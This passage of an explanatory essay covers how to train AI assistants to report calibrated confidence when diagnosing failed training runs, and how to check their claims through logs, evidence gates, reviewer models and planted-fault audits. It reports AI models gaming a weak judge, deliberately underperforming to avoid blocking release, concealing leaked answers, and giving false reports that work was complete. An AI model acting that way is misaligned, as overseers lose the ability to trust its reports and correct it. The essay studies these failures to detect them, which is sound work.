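| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
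| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task, with little loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, with mathematics problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was about 73% with either reward.

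The improvement only partly carried over to other tasks, where the gap was still 21 points. Those tasks also consisted of short questions with definite answers. Diagnosing a failed training run differs from them much more than they differ from one another, so the error there could well be larger.

The model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After ordinary training, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 50% of the time, no better than chance. The new reward raised this to 69%, which is useful but far from reliable.

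Asking a model to think more about its uncertainty helped much less than training it with the new reward. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

On unfamiliar questions, the trained model still sometimes gave high confidence to incompatible answers in separate attempts. An assistant with this flaw might report 80% confidence that the learning rate caused a failed run, then in another session report 80% confidence that bad data caused it.

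### Penalties for wrong answers

A developer can also reward an assistant for leaving a question open. Suppose a correct diagnosis scores one point, leaving the cause open scores zero, and a wrong diagnosis loses k points. Naming a cause that has probability p of being right then scores p − k(1 − p) on average. With a penalty of 3, a guess with a 71% chance of being right scores an average of 0.71 − 3 × 0.29 = −0.16, so the assistant does better by leaving the cause open. Naming a cause scores better than leaving it open only when p is above k/(k + 1), which is 75% in this example.

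Kalai and colleagues propose in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that test instructions should state the confidence required to answer. A model could then learn to answer more readily when the threshold is 50% and a wrong answer loses 1 point, and more cautiously when the threshold is 90% and a wrong answer loses 9.

For a failed run, the right threshold depends on how many resources testing takes. In the earlier example, restarting without a test made sense only above 98% confidence if the test took few resources, but above 65% if it took many. Those thresholds correspond to penalties of 49 and about 1.9, so no single penalty fits both cases. If the assistant names its leading hypothesis and reports 71% confidence in it, the team can make either decision, whereas "cause unknown" leaves out both the hypothesis and the confidence.

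A heavy penalty for wrong answers can teach a model never to answer. Suppose an assistant is right 78% of the time but can't tell its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones. With a penalty of 9, naming a cause scores 0.78 − 9 × 0.22 = −1.2 on average, so the best policy is to leave every case open. Under the Brier score, the same assistant does best by saying 78% each time, which is at least informative.

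### Declining to answer and answering well

Two of Anthropic's models illustrate the trade-off. Claude Mythos 5 gained by answering more questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained by declining to answer. Mythos 5's net scores were much higher than Opus 4.8's on all four tests of factual knowledge.

The order reversed when the prompt lacked something the model needed. Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that called for a tool the model did not have, such as one for running code or reading a file. Another 500 referred to something missing, such as an attachment the user had forgotten to include. Opus 4.8 invented a result in 5% of the first set and 9% of the second, compared with 13% and 18% for Mythos 5.

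Anthropic attributes both patterns to Mythos 5 being more inclined to attempt an answer. The tool prompts came from cases where an older model had failed, so models probably invent things less often in ordinary use. But a researcher who writes "the attached log shows the crash" and forgets to attach it is better off with Opus 4.8, and a developer who compared only the knowledge scores would not have noticed this difference.

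Recognizing missing evidence may be a different skill from recognizing the limits of one's knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that they should have been unable or unlikely to answer. Some questions were about invented people and places. Others came with a document from which the researchers had removed the answer, much like a log with the crucial entry missing. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on the document questions and tenth on the questions about invented people and places, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked eleventh and first, respectively.

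Models that declined or hedged more often weren't reliably better calibrated when they did answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 86% of cases, more than any other model, but its calibration was middling. Fourteen models are too few to show that these abilities are unrelated. Still, a developer who trains an assistant to say "I don't know" shouldn't assume that this also improves the percentages it gives.

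Şenol and colleagues also found that a confidence figure can be ambiguous. They told the models to report zero confidence when giving no answer, but some models often reported 95 to 98%, apparently as their confidence that declining was right. A diagnosis should therefore state which claim each percentage refers to, as in "95% confident that the logs are not enough to identify the cause".

### Confessions

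An assistant can give a well-calibrated percentage without having run the tests it describes. In December 2025, OpenAI published a method for training models to admit such shortcomings in a separate report, called a confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and gives follow-up results.

The model first answers as usual, then receives an instruction to list the objectives a good answer should have met, state whether it met each one and why, and describe any uncertainties or judgment calls. A second model judges this report and rewards it only for honesty. The reward for the original answer stays the same whatever the report contains, so a model that cheated keeps that reward and receives more for admitting it.

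A model that has learned to fool one judge might try to fool the other, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing with a trick, the trick has the higher expected reward. Denying the trick to the second judge might also work half the time, but the model can instead show that judge how the trick worked. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying.

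OpenAI tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts with strict word counts, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was poor at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures. Yet the model's confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate until nearly all of them were right.

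Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training, using tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misbehavior as the reason it had failed an objective. Before training, it more often said it was unsure whether the misbehavior had occurred. Results worsened on one test of whether the model deliberately did badly after reading that a high score would prevent its release. It often admitted giving wrong answers but not why.

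Confessions were less reliable when the model had failed because it was confused, which limits their value for diagnosis. An assistant has the information it needs to admit that it never started a rerun, but if it copied a loss value from the wrong job, it may not have detected the mistake. Such mix-ups accounted for most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced in research agents' papers.

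The judge doesn't need to know the correct answer, so developers can train confessions on almost any task, including failures that nobody has explained. But a judge that doesn't know the answer may reward a humble tone. The graders that trained Mythos 5 seem to have encouraged it to flag minor decisions as judgment calls. With a similar judge, a confession might score well by listing ten small caveats, even if it doesn't admit that the rerun never took place. Tone doesn't affect the Brier score, which compares a stated probability with an outcome.

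One of Anthropic's tests supports asking about shortcomings separately. Its models worked on problems whose answers could leak through badly secured files. Models that had seen a leaked answer nearly always acknowledged it when asked in a follow-up message. They were less forthcoming in their first report, and Mythos 5 omitted the leak in about a quarter of cases even when instructed to report it. When the instructions described using leaked answers as cheating, all the models became less likely to mention the leak in their explanations. A researcher who wants to hear about skipped tests should probably ask in neutral terms.

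Honesty training can also have side effects. Self-report fine-tuning, a related method, trains a model on conversations in which it answers a factual question, lying half the time, and then truthfully says whether it lied. Chaurasia, Tan and Li note in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that the model afterward makes more factual mistakes on similar questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this risk by storing the honest behavior in a small add-on to the model. The add-on stays off while the model works, so training it can't change the work.

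### When training leaves honesty to chance

A model that has learned to admit failure can stop doing so when later training rewards only success. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, using a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught a small Qwen model to acknowledge failed attempts. They then trained it further in 20 separate runs, which rewarded only correct solutions and differed only in their random seeds.

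The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Six runs that differed only in how the software divided each batch of data, and therefore in rounding errors, ended with admission rates between 19% and 85%. A developer who trains one model and checks only its accuracy therefore learns little about how honestly the model reports failure.

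This behavior seems to have drifted because the reward did not constrain it. To test that explanation, Feng and colleagues trained models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question", at first with no rule for when to use it. Its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A fixed requirement, such as listing unexamined causes in every diagnosis, may likewise survive training better than a general willingness to admit gaps.

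A penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts halved the variation in admissions of failure between runs, though the small models solved somewhat fewer puzzles. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, it also reduced the share of failures presented as successes from 27% to 14%.

Rewarding admissions of failure directly can also work, but only if the model still makes some during training, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. All these models were small by current standards. Smaller tests with two other model families did not show such large differences, so the problem isn't universal.

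### Matching the words to the doubt

Many researchers will pay more attention to an assistant's wording than to its percentages. Unless the assistant has been specially trained, its wording is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time.

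When a question left out necessary context and the models answered anyway, they mentioned the gap or their assumption in only 27 of 471 answers. Similarly, if two runs failed one night and a researcher asked why "the run" failed, an assistant might diagnose one without mentioning that there were two.

To train a model to express its uncertainty accurately, developers first need to measure that uncertainty. A common method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten answers agree, the model's internal confidence in that answer is about 70%. Its wording is faithful if it conveys about that much confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 for faithfulness, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

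*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes training small open models in two stages. The model first learned to attach a confidence score to each sentence. It earned a reward when the scores matched its internal confidence, and a larger one for good matches if it had also accurately predicted how well they would match. A second model then replaced the scores with suitable hedges and smoothed the text.

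Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a refined version of that scale from 0.60 to 0.82, and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them. The training used one set of trivia questions, but scores also improved on nine other question sets, including mathematics.

An assistant's wording can faithfully reflect its internal confidence even when its diagnosis is wrong. If it blames the learning rate in all ten attempts, faithful wording should sound certain, even if the true cause was a corrupted file. The trained Llama model answered only 41% of questions correctly, and its internal confidence predicted correctness less well than after the same training without the extra weight for self-prediction (Brier scores of 0.26 and 0.20, where lower is better). Faithful hedges are useful because they show when the assistant might have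 answered differently, but a developer needs cases with known causes to make its confidence match its accuracy.

### Confidence over a long investigation

Most of these results come from single questions, but diagnosing a run can take dozens of steps. If a diagnosis depends on ten steps all being right, and each has an independent 95% chance, the diagnosis has only about a 60% chance of being right.

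Real investigations don't follow that formula. An agent can repeat a failed command or abandon a mistaken approach, so one bad step need not make the result wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason why accurate confidence in each step doesn't ensure accurate confidence in the whole investigation. Errors can also share a source, as when an assistant misreads a timestamp and bases every later step on it.

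Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore trained an agent to predict the final outcome. The agent, again based on a small Qwen model, did household tasks in a text-based game and stated at every step how likely it was to finish the task. During training, Hathidara scored each estimate with a version of the Brier score once the outcome was known.

Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Much of that improvement came from simply lowering the agent's confidence overall, from an average of 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent completed only about 20% of its attempts, and because failed attempts lasted longer, just 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have had an even lower error.

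Besides becoming more pessimistic, the agent got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. It did not get better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task, though in a second game it showed some of that ability in the first few steps.

If the same happened in diagnosis, the assistant would learn that silent failures are harder to explain than crashes, without learning to notice when a particular investigation had gone wrong. A team could use its reported uncertainty to decide which failures to give to a person, but not to choose between two sessions that reached different diagnoses of the same failure.

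An assistant's tools also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that evidence-gathering tools, which return noisy results, made agents overconfident, while tools that verify an answer and give definite feedback kept the agents' reasoning better grounded. So an assistant's confidence may need more correction after it has read five forum posts about similar crashes than after it has run a test. In the study, training agents with a reward that clearly separated the incentives for right and wrong answers reduced the overconfidence.

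*DualStake* (2026) trains research agents to give separate confidence levels for their evidence and their answer. An assistant diagnosing a run could likewise be 99% sure that GPU 17 was the first to report a timeout but only 40% sure that it was broken.

### Training on planted faults

A developer could combine these methods to train an assistant on failed runs. This is a proposal, since the experiments above used questions, puzzles and games. It might work as follows:

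1. The developer plants known faults in small training runs, such as a corrupted data file or a checkpoint without its optimizer state.
2. The assistant reads the logs, runs any tests it can afford, and assigns a probability to each cause on a fixed list. The list includes "a combination" and "something else".
3. In some cases, the developer removes evidence until the logs fit two causes equally well, as Damani and colleagues did by removing paragraphs.
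4. A program scores the probabilities against the planted fault.
5. A separate judge rewards an honest account of which tests the assistant ran.

When there are several possible causes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors in their probabilities. Suppose a recent code change caused a loss spike, and three assistants give the probabilities below.

| Assistant | Bad data | Optimizer | Hardware | Code change | Score (lower is better) |
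|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaims | 1% | 95% | 1% | 3% | 1.84 |
| Ran no tests and admits it | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Ruled out data and hardware | 2% | 48% | 2% | 48% | 0.50 |

None of the assistants found the cause, but the one that correctly ruled out two possible causes gets the best score because it narrowed the search. The list of possible causes has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise an assistant could earn credit for ruling out things that are obviously irrelevant.

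The same score discourages guessing when the logs aren't enough to identify the cause. If two causes are equally likely, an assistant that gives each 50% always scores 0.50. One that gives 95% to one cause and 5% to the other scores 0.005 when it is right and 1.805 when it is wrong, an average of about 0.91.

Developers would need to choose the mix of planted faults carefully, because the assistant would learn how common each fault is in its training cases. If a quarter of those cases involved corrupted files, the assistant might start with an estimate near 25% for that fault, even on a cluster where such files are rare. Hardware caused most of the interruptions in Meta's large run, but a developer who plants faults in software would produce a very different mix. Varying the proportions and stating them in the prompt might teach the assistant to adjust its estimates to match.

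Some failures would be hard to plant, such as a spike that needs a particular batch and a particular model state and may never appear in a small run. The developer would therefore have to test the trained assistant on real failures whose causes engineers had already established, and keep those cases out of training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, moving from one kind of short question to another undid part of the gain. Moving from a planted fault on one server to an unexplained spike on thousands of GPUs is a much larger change.

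## How can a diagnosis be checked?

A researcher can check much of a diagnosis without knowing what caused the failure, because the assistant's commands and their outputs are recorded. The researcher splits the report into claims small enough to be true or false on their own, then looks for the log line, command or test that supports each one.

In an invented example, an assistant writes "hardware ruled out" in a report on the loss spike at step 41,200. It bases this claim on a rerun on other machines, so the claim has five parts.

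| Part of the claim | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| The assistant reran the job. | The command that submitted it, and the cluster's own entry showing that it ran past step 41,200 |
| The rerun used other machines. | The server lists of both jobs, with no server in common |
| Nothing else changed. | The same code version, settings, checkpoint and order of data in both jobs |
| The spike came back. | The loss log of the second job |
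| Hardware did not cause the spike. | No single record, because this is a conclusion from the other four |

The first four parts take a few minutes to check. If the cluster has no entry for the second job, the rerun never took place. If the transcript contains only a search of the error logs, the claim overstates what the assistant checked.

Software can do some of the checking. The method in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) has a model divide an agent's result into small claims and collect evidence for and against each one. If the transcript contains no evidence, the model must record that. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that requires claims about an agent's actions to cite a specific event or command. A program then checks simple facts, such as whether the command ran, whether events happened in the stated order and whether a file exists.

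An assistant may edit a fix after testing it, so a reviewer needs to check whether the test came after the last edit. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the final file differed from every version the model had run.

A researcher with little time should first check reports that claim success. In two of the benchmark's three kinds of task, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, but with so few reports, the true rate of contradictions for this group could still be as high as 13%.

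### What tracing misses

Tracing can reveal that a reported check never ran. Smyth and colleagues used it to expose false claims of a complete review. However, tracing does not detect wrong inferences from real data.

Suppose all four records for "hardware ruled out" are in order. The rerun started from the checkpoint at step 41,000. If a faulty chip had produced wrong numbers before that step, the checkpoint would contain them, and the spike would return on perfectly healthy machines. The rerun counts against a fault after step 41,000 but says little about an earlier one. No log line would reveal the mistake. The researcher has to ask what else could have produced the same result. (The assistant's estimate of 2% for a hardware fault, in the earlier example, did not allow for this possibility.)

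A real test can also be too narrow to support the claim based on it. In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, a program hung when it started with a certain plugin. The agent tested the rebuilt plugin with a simulated version of the program, and the test passed. It told the user that the program should now start normally, but the real program still hung. A researcher could have caught the error by checking what the test covered as well as whether it passed.

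The transcript itself needs to be read carefully. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) separates what an agent wrote from what its tools returned. The line "GPU check passed" is evidence if a diagnostic program printed it after testing the GPU, but worthless if the assistant wrote a script that always prints it.

Even a tool's output can be false. *Hearsay* (2026) describes 14 runs in which a planted program was meant to report a failed test as passed, both to a coding agent and in the agent's record. It succeeded in 11. A separate operating-system-level log of the programs' activity showed the deception in all 11 and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs. For a training run, the equivalent is to compare the assistant's transcript with records the assistant can't edit, such as the cluster's scheduler and monitoring logs.

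Checking a report's claims against the log also won't reveal what the report leaves out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their logs in several thousand real sessions and found that the reports mentioned only about one in eleven actions. Most of those omissions are harmless, since researchers don't need a list of every file an agent opened. But a researcher should also list every job the assistant launched and check that the report accounts for each one. This would reveal, for example, that an assistant ran a job ten times and reported only the best result.

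These checks are possible only if someone kept records of the run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that carry out research. It found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### Blocking claims that lack evidence

A team can keep a claim out of the report until the evidence for it exists, instead of tracing claims afterward. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, built a system that does this for research agents, using two gates.

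At the first gate, before any code runs, the agent must submit a contract that lists the evidence it will produce: a run identifier, the files it will save, and the measurements it will record, with their acceptable ranges. The gate rejects contracts with missing entries or placeholders such as "to be generated".

After the work is finished, the second gate looks up the identifier in MLflow, a widely used program for recording experiments. It checks that the run exists, that it finished and that the promised files are there. If the contract requires particular measurements, the gate also checks that they fall within range. The result can enter the report only if it passes these checks.

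Chen tested three setups, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on eight small machine-learning tasks. The agent without gates was only prompted to reflect on and criticize its own work. It claimed success on all eight tasks, but none of the claims passed verification. With only the second gate, two tasks failed verification. With both gates, seven tasks passed, and the first gate blocked the eighth because its contract contained a placeholder. The two-gate system took 26 minutes in total, compared with 24 for the agent without gates.

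The contrast between eight false claims and none is less dramatic than it looks. The agent without gates did not have to record its work in MLflow, so some of its claims may have failed only because it did the work without recording it. Chen ran each task once per setup, with a model that is now old, and the paper's tables give both five and six as the number of tasks that passed with the second gate alone. That gate stopped both unsupported claims that reached it. Adding the first gate mainly helped by catching bad contracts before the agent spent time on them. In one task, for example, the agent had promised eight measurements, but its training code recorded only five.

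A team could allow the assistant to call a fix "verified" only if it supplied the ID of a finished job whose settings differed from those of the failed training run in exactly one place, along with a loss log that continued past the point of failure. This rule would stop an assistant from reporting a verified fix while the test was still in the queue, but it would not prevent the mistaken inference about the checkpoint, because every required record would exist.

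### Finding the step where an investigation went wrong

A long transcript may contain dozens of small errors, most of them harmless. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for the first error the agent did not recover from.

The system writes rules that the agent's work should satisfy. Some come from the agent's tool descriptions and any policy it has to follow, and others from what has happened so far in the run. In one example, a shop assistant looks up a product and tells the customer that there are 11 T-shirt options available. The system writes a rule that this number must match the tool's output, then recounts the options. If the numbers differ, it logs the step, the broken rule and the part of the transcript that contradicts the agent. A language model reads the transcript and this log, then names the decisive step and the type of error. It can also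 answer "inconclusive".

Barke and colleagues tested the system on 170 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive step. The table shows how often a GPT-5 judge found exactly that step, with and without the log of broken rules. The last row is an average weighted by the number of runs.

| Type of run | Runs | Judge alone | Judge with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
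| Cloud incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| All runs | 170 | 49% | 55% |

With the log, the judge also identified the error type correctly more often, in about 50% of cases overall, up from 43%. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, an announcement based on 115 runs, reports larger gains of 23.6 percentage points in identifying the step and 22.9 in identifying the cause. The table is a better guide to how much the log helps, because its two columns differ only in whether the judge saw the log.

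The cloud incidents are the closest match to diagnosing a training run, and the log hardly helped the judge on them. Those transcripts had a median of only three main steps, so the judge could usually find the right one without the log. An investigation of a failed training run is likely to be much longer, but the gain was just as small on the web and file tasks, which were also long.

Diagnoses are hard to check partly because a broken rule can be a symptom rather than the cause. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on the missing file. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the agent. The block stood out in the log, and the judge mistook it for the cause. Blaming the first GPU to report a timeout risks the same mistake.

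### Asking the assistant

The easiest check is to ask a follow-up question. In the test with leaked answers described earlier, Anthropic's models often did not disclose a source they had used, but usually did when asked. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time in a similar coding test.

The researcher therefore has to ask, and the wording matters. "Are you sure?" invites a sycophantic assistant to retract a correct diagnosis. A request for a record gives it less to agree with. Useful questions include:

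- Which job shows that the spike came back, and which servers did it use?
- Which tests did you start but not finish?
- Did any result count against your diagnosis?
- What else could explain the result of the rerun?

The answers are claims too, and the researcher can trace them in the same way. An admission is usually more informative than a denial, because the assistant may deny a mistake it hasn't noticed.

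Challenging a claim can take some time. The cases that Yang and colleagues followed from the disputed report to its resolution took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded work by the agent, which often included fixing the original task. These cases can't show how often agents admit fault, because the researchers selected only those in which the agent eventually did.

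### Review by a second model

Few researchers will trace every claim by hand, so a team may ask a second model to do it. Results vary widely.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to judge claims that simple matching rules could not settle. They then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that they found unsupported. They drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

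Yang and colleagues had much better results with GPT-6 Astra. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct. When they had it check the report claim by claim, using a list of common kinds of misreporting, it caught 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same researchers wrote the list and labeled the claims, so the model may have done well partly by learning their standards. Some of its false alarms occurred because it was too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterward, although that kind of installation normally creates it.

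Even a good reviewer's alarms can often be false when most claims are faithful. This reviewer wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful claims. If only 5% of an assistant's claims were unfaithful, about a third of the alarms would be false.

Model reviewers also have known biases. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases when the answers switched places. Two weaker models usually preferred an answer padded with repetition. Reviewers may also be swayed by confident wording at the end of a diagnosis, which is a serious flaw when they are checking whether that confidence is justified.

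Models can also favor output attributed to their own model family. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of bad behavior and told it that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. It graded more leniently when told the model was Claude, but only by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

A team can reduce these biases by hiding who wrote the report, switching the order when it compares two diagnoses, and using a reviewer from a different developer. It can also limit what the reviewer reads. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, the reviewing model receives a claim and the source it cites, but not the investigator's conversation, so the rest of the investigator's account can't bias the review. This reviewer can't notice evidence that the investigator failed to cite, but a second reviewer with the full transcript could look for it.

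The team should test the reviewer before relying on it, by inserting false claims into accurate reports and counting how many it catches. A reviewer that catches every report of a rerun that never happened may still accept a false claim that hardware was ruled out, because it can make the same mistake about the checkpoint as the assistant.

### Auditing an assistant with planted faults

Checking one report shows only whether that report matches the record. To learn how far to trust an assistant in general, a team needs to test it on many failures with known causes. The easiest way to get these is to plant faults in small training runs. A useful set includes several kinds of case.

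| Case | What the auditor prepares | What a good report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable fault | One fault that the available evidence can reveal | The cause and the evidence for it |
| Misleading clue | A fault, plus a harmless code change made just before the failure | No blame for the change unless a test supports it |
| Undetermined cause | Records that fit two faults equally well | Both candidates, and a test that would separate them |
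| No fault | A healthy run with a brief, harmless loss spike | No invented cause |

Cases where the logs don't determine the cause need the most preparation. The auditor can run the same job twice, with a different fault each time, and remove the records that distinguish the two runs. An expert should then try to tell the remaining logs apart. If the expert succeeds, "not determined" is the wrong answer. The auditor also has to prevent the assistant from running new jobs in these cases, because the assistant could otherwise find the cause by experiment.

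An assistant that always answers "not determined" would get all of these cases right, so the auditor should report an assistant's success on them separately from its success on identifiable faults. The auditor should also score the evidence separately from the answer, as Cloud-OpsBench does, and trace the claims in each report.

An audit should also check how a model describes the flaws it finds. Anthropic gave its models datasets with planted flaws and a small program to analyze them. Claude Mythos 5 noticed every flaw but tended to describe them as deliberate choices. In one case, the program counted people with no recorded age as zero years old. Mythos 5 mentioned that this lowered the average but called it a "convention" and kept it, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 fixed it and told the user. Both models would get a perfect score if the audit only counted detections.

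An auditor can test reporting without using a cluster. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model receives a finished transcript that contains clear failures, such as tests that did not pass, and a request to summarize the work, sometimes with praise for a great job. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. A team could run the same test on transcripts of old investigations and check whether the assistant mentions failures such as a crashed rerun.

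Some models behave better when they suspect a test, so planted cases should look like ordinary requests. Mixing in real failures that engineers have already solved also helps, as long as the answers are not in files the assistant can read.

### How many diagnoses an audit needs

Suppose an assistant claims 90% confidence in each of n diagnoses, but only 75% of them are right. An auditor can judge whether the gap of 15 percentage points could be bad luck by comparing it with the standard error. If the stated confidence were accurate, the share of correct diagnoses would vary around 90% with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n).

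Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence in each diagnosis, but only 75% are correct. After 20 diagnoses, the standard error is 6.7 points, so the 15-point gap is about 2 standard errors. If the assistant really had a 90% chance of being right each time, it would get 15 or fewer of 20 right about 4% of the time. After 100 diagnoses, the standard error is 3 points and the gap is 5 standard errors. The chance of 75 or fewer correct diagnoses is then about 1 in 77,000.

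A small audit can also miss the problem. An assistant that is right 75% of the time will get 16 or more of 20 diagnoses right in about 41% of audits, so an auditor who raises an alarm at 15 or fewer correct would miss the overconfidence that often. With 100 diagnoses and an alarm at 84 or fewer correct, the risk of a false alarm is again about 4%, but the auditor would catch this assistant about 99% of the time.

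Detecting a smaller gap takes far more diagnoses. For a gap of size d to equal 2 standard errors, the auditor needs n = 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 / d² diagnoses, which is 16 for a gap of 15 percentage points and 144 for a gap of 5. Only diagnoses made at 90% confidence count toward these totals. If the assistant claims 90% in a quarter of its reports, the auditor needs about 400 reports to collect 100 such diagnoses.

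The calculation assumes that the diagnoses are independent, which they rarely are. Ten failures from the same project share code, hardware and logging habits, so an assistant that misunderstands one may misunderstand them all. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases per project and r measures how alike those cases are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an r of about 0.15 for how far coding agents departed from their plans. If the same value held for diagnoses, 100 cases from ten projects would give about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the gap would shrink from 5 standard errors to 3.3. An auditor therefore learns more by adding cases from new projects than by adding more from the same ones.

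Calibration alone won't show whether the assistant can tell its good diagnoses from its bad ones, so the auditor should also calculate a Brier score.

### When nobody finds the cause

Some real failures stay unexplained, for example because the team runs out of time or the run recovers after a rollback. An audit that leaves these cases out probably omits the hardest ones, which the assistant is more likely to have been wrong about.

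Suppose an assistant made 100 diagnoses at 90% confidence. Engineers later established the cause in 70 cases, and the assistant had been right in 63 of them. That 90% accuracy matches its stated confidence, but its accuracy across all 100 cases could be anywhere from 63%, if it was wrong in all 30 unexplained cases, to 93%, if it was right in all of them. The auditor should report this range. Yang and colleagues similarly set aside 56 of the 395 misreported claims they were classifying, because the records did not establish the relevant facts.

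The team can narrow the range by choosing some of the unexplained cases at random and using the compute needed to solve them. If it chose 15 of the 30, solved them all, and found that the assistant had been right in 9, the best estimate for all 30 would be 18, and the overall accuracy would be about 81%. Without random selection, engineers would pick the cases that looked easiest. Any of the 15 that the team doesn't solve will still add uncertainty to the estimate.

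An auditor can also score the assistant's predictions about tests. Before a short rerun with the old code, the assistant could state a 15% chance that the spike will disappear. The rerun settles that prediction within hours, even if the team never learns what caused the original spike. The auditor can measure calibration over many such predictions. However, an assistant may predict test results well and still misinterpret them.

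The team should record the cause of the failure as "not determined", even if a workaround got training going again. It should keep the checkpoint, the logs, the code version and a list of the tests already run. If the spike returns in a later run, engineers can compare the two failures and may be able to run a test that was not possible after only one.
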